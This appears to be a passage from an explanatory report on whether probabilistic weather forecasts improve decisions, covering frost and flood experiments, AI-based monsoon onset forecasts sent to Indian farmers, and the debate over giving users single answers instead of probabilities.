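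People in the experiment also used probabilities badly. On nights when the chance of frost was between 17% and 23%, those given a percentage left the roads unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those given only a temperature. They were much better than the temperature-only group, however, at avoiding needless salting when the chance of frost was below the threshold at which salting was worth its cost. Hardly anyone worked out that threshold, and only two of the 155 people who saw probabilities described weighing the cost against the penalty. Those who said they had acted on a percentage gave an average cut-off of about 31%.

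The benefit also depended on the order in which people saw the forecasts. Among those who saw the inaccurate forecasts first, the differences between formats were not significant, even after the forecasts improved. The participants were young, the sums were small and every forecast was for the coming night. In *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, Grounds (2016) noted that it was still unclear whether all users benefit equally from probabilities, and so examined cognitive and demographic differences.

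*Do probabilistic forecasts lead to better decisions?* (Ramos, van Andel and Pappenberger, 2013) describes a game played at a 2012 conference of the European Geosciences Union, in which participants responded to flood forecasts. According to the Flood Forecasting Service's *Uncertainty in flooding predictions* (2013), 80 hydrologists judged six scenarios with uncertainty bands, then the same six in a different order without them. With the bands, they chose the right action more often and paid less, especially in compensation for floods they had missed. They were more cautious without the bands. Practice should have helped them in the second round, so their better results in the first probably weren't due to the order of the rounds. Still, a conference game with six scenarios is very different from making decisions in a flood control room.

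### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

In the largest test outside the laboratory, India's agriculture ministry sent weekly text messages to about 38 million farmers in 13 states in May and June 2025. The messages gave the chances that the monsoon rains would begin locally in the coming weeks. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind them.

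To suit planting decisions, the definition of onset requires the rains to begin with a five-day wet spell and no ten-day dry spell to follow within 30 days, since a dry spell may kill seedlings. To forecast onset directly 30 days ahead, a model would need useful rain forecasts for 60 days, which no current AI model provides.

Aitken and colleagues used 124 years of rain-gauge records to calculate, for each area, the chance of onset in each coming week given that the rains had not yet begun. In one area around 18°N, if there has been no onset by 26 June, the chance for the following week is 9% based on the ordinary historical record and 42% once the delay is taken into account. Farmers already know that the rains are late, so a forecast is useful to them only if it is more accurate than the second estimate.

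NeuralGCM, run as a 30-member ensemble, often failed that test beyond the first week or two. Its raw probabilities were overconfident, and even after correction they were no better than the updated record on some measures. The team then combined the record with rain forecasts from NeuralGCM and AIFS in a statistical model that weighted each source differently at each lead time. In tests on 2000 to 2024, the combined forecast improved on the updated record by about 15% one week ahead, and the improvement shrank as the lead time increased to four weeks.

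The combined system used a deterministic version of AIFS and only the average rainfall of the NeuralGCM members. Its probabilities came from fitting to past outcomes, so its success supports stating uncertainty but doesn't show that ensemble spread is valuable.

The 2025 season was a hard test because the monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, and then stalled for more than two weeks. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) reports that AIFS and NeuralGCM both captured this pattern in forecasts started on 20 May. The probabilities sent to farmers scored about 20% better than the ordinary historical record. The evaluation excludes messages to 7 of the 28 areas, where the rains had already begun, by the farming definition, before the first message went out.

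#### Whether the messages helped

There is much less evidence on the forecasts' effect than on their skill. PxD's *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers*, from a partner in the programme, quotes a projection by the economist Michael Kremer, who helped design the programme, of more than \$100 in return for each dollar spent. The trial in PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* compared 1,007 farmers in Odisha who received voice calls and text messages with 1,051 who received only texts. Both groups got the forecast, so the trial can measure the effect of adding calls but not the value of the forecast itself.

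Better evidence that farmers respond comes from an earlier trial in the state of Telangana, which used a different forecast, issued about 40 days before the monsoon. The trial covered about 250 villages, according to the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*. The Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025) reports that farmers who had expected a shorter season than the forecast indicated planted more land and spent 34% more before the harvest. Those who had expected a longer season cut back. The forecast had been right in each of the previous ten years, though J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, reports that it was about 73% accurate in tests over fifty years. Neither trial compared forecasts that gave probabilities with forecasts that gave a single date.

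Aitken and colleagues argue that harvests from one season could not settle the question anyway. They imagine a farmer who earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought, which happens one year in ten. With insurance, the farmer would earn 81 in a normal year and 16 in a drought. Without a forecast, the farmer does best to go uninsured and earns 90 on average. A forecast then identifies the one year in five when the risk of drought is 50%, and the farmer insures only in those years. Average income falls slightly, to 89.7, but the farmer is better off because avoiding a year with no income matters more than the small loss in average income. Measuring only income would therefore make the forecast look harmful. The simplest cost-loss model also leaves out this benefit, since it counts only average expense.

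### Users who need one answer

Many users do not want a probability distribution. LeClerc quotes Major General Michael Walsh of the US Army Corps of Engineers, who told meteorologists in 2013, "We need less data and more decision-level information." A flood-barrier operator must either close the gates or leave them open. *Applying probabilistic flood forecasting in flood management*, published by the UK government, asks what the operator should do when only some forecasts show flooding. *Making Decisions Using Uncertain Forecasts* (Green, Kabir and colleagues, 2017), a study for the Environment Agency, warns that more information does not necessarily lead to better decisions, particularly when the forecasts conflict.

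Zhu and colleagues give the standard reply that users can turn any probability into a yes or a no by applying a threshold. If the chance of rain is 80%, users with cost-loss ratios below 0.8 act and the others do not. Aitken and colleagues state more formally that if probabilities are reliable, no user does worse on average with them than with a yes-or-no message made from them. Anyone who has the probability can work out the message, but the message alone does not give the probability. Their result assumes that people understand the numbers, so they tested the wording of their messages with groups of farmers.

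A threshold is easy to apply only if someone has set it. Zhu and colleagues concede that little is known about most users' cost-loss ratios, and that a loss of life has no obvious price. An organisation that has not agreed on a threshold before the event will have to argue about it while the river rises. A single forecast avoids that argument and is easier to act on, but it hides the decision about how much risk to accept, which someone still has to make.

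A plain instruction does not guarantee action either. In LeClerc's experiment, advice that was always right did not lead to significantly better decisions than a temperature forecast alone. LeClerc notes that 40% of residents under mandatory evacuation orders stayed during Hurricane Ike in 2008, despite warnings of certain death.

Even users who plan for a single temperature may need a forecast distribution to choose it. Suppose a heating supplier loses nine times as much for each degree a day is colder than planned as for each degree it is warmer. The best temperature to plan for is the one with a 10% chance of something colder. If the forecast distribution is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, that is 3.8 degrees below the mean. A single forecast near the mean would serve only a supplier whose losses are the same in both directions. For other suppliers, the forecasting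 office can calculate the right temperature from the distribution and give them only that number.

The strongest reason to do without probabilities at day ten is that many decisions can wait. The cost-loss model treats each choice as final, but if protection costs no more three days ahead than ten days ahead, a fruit grower should wait for the more accurate three-day forecast. Probabilities at day ten are most useful to people who have to commit early, such as a farmer choosing a crop before the rains.
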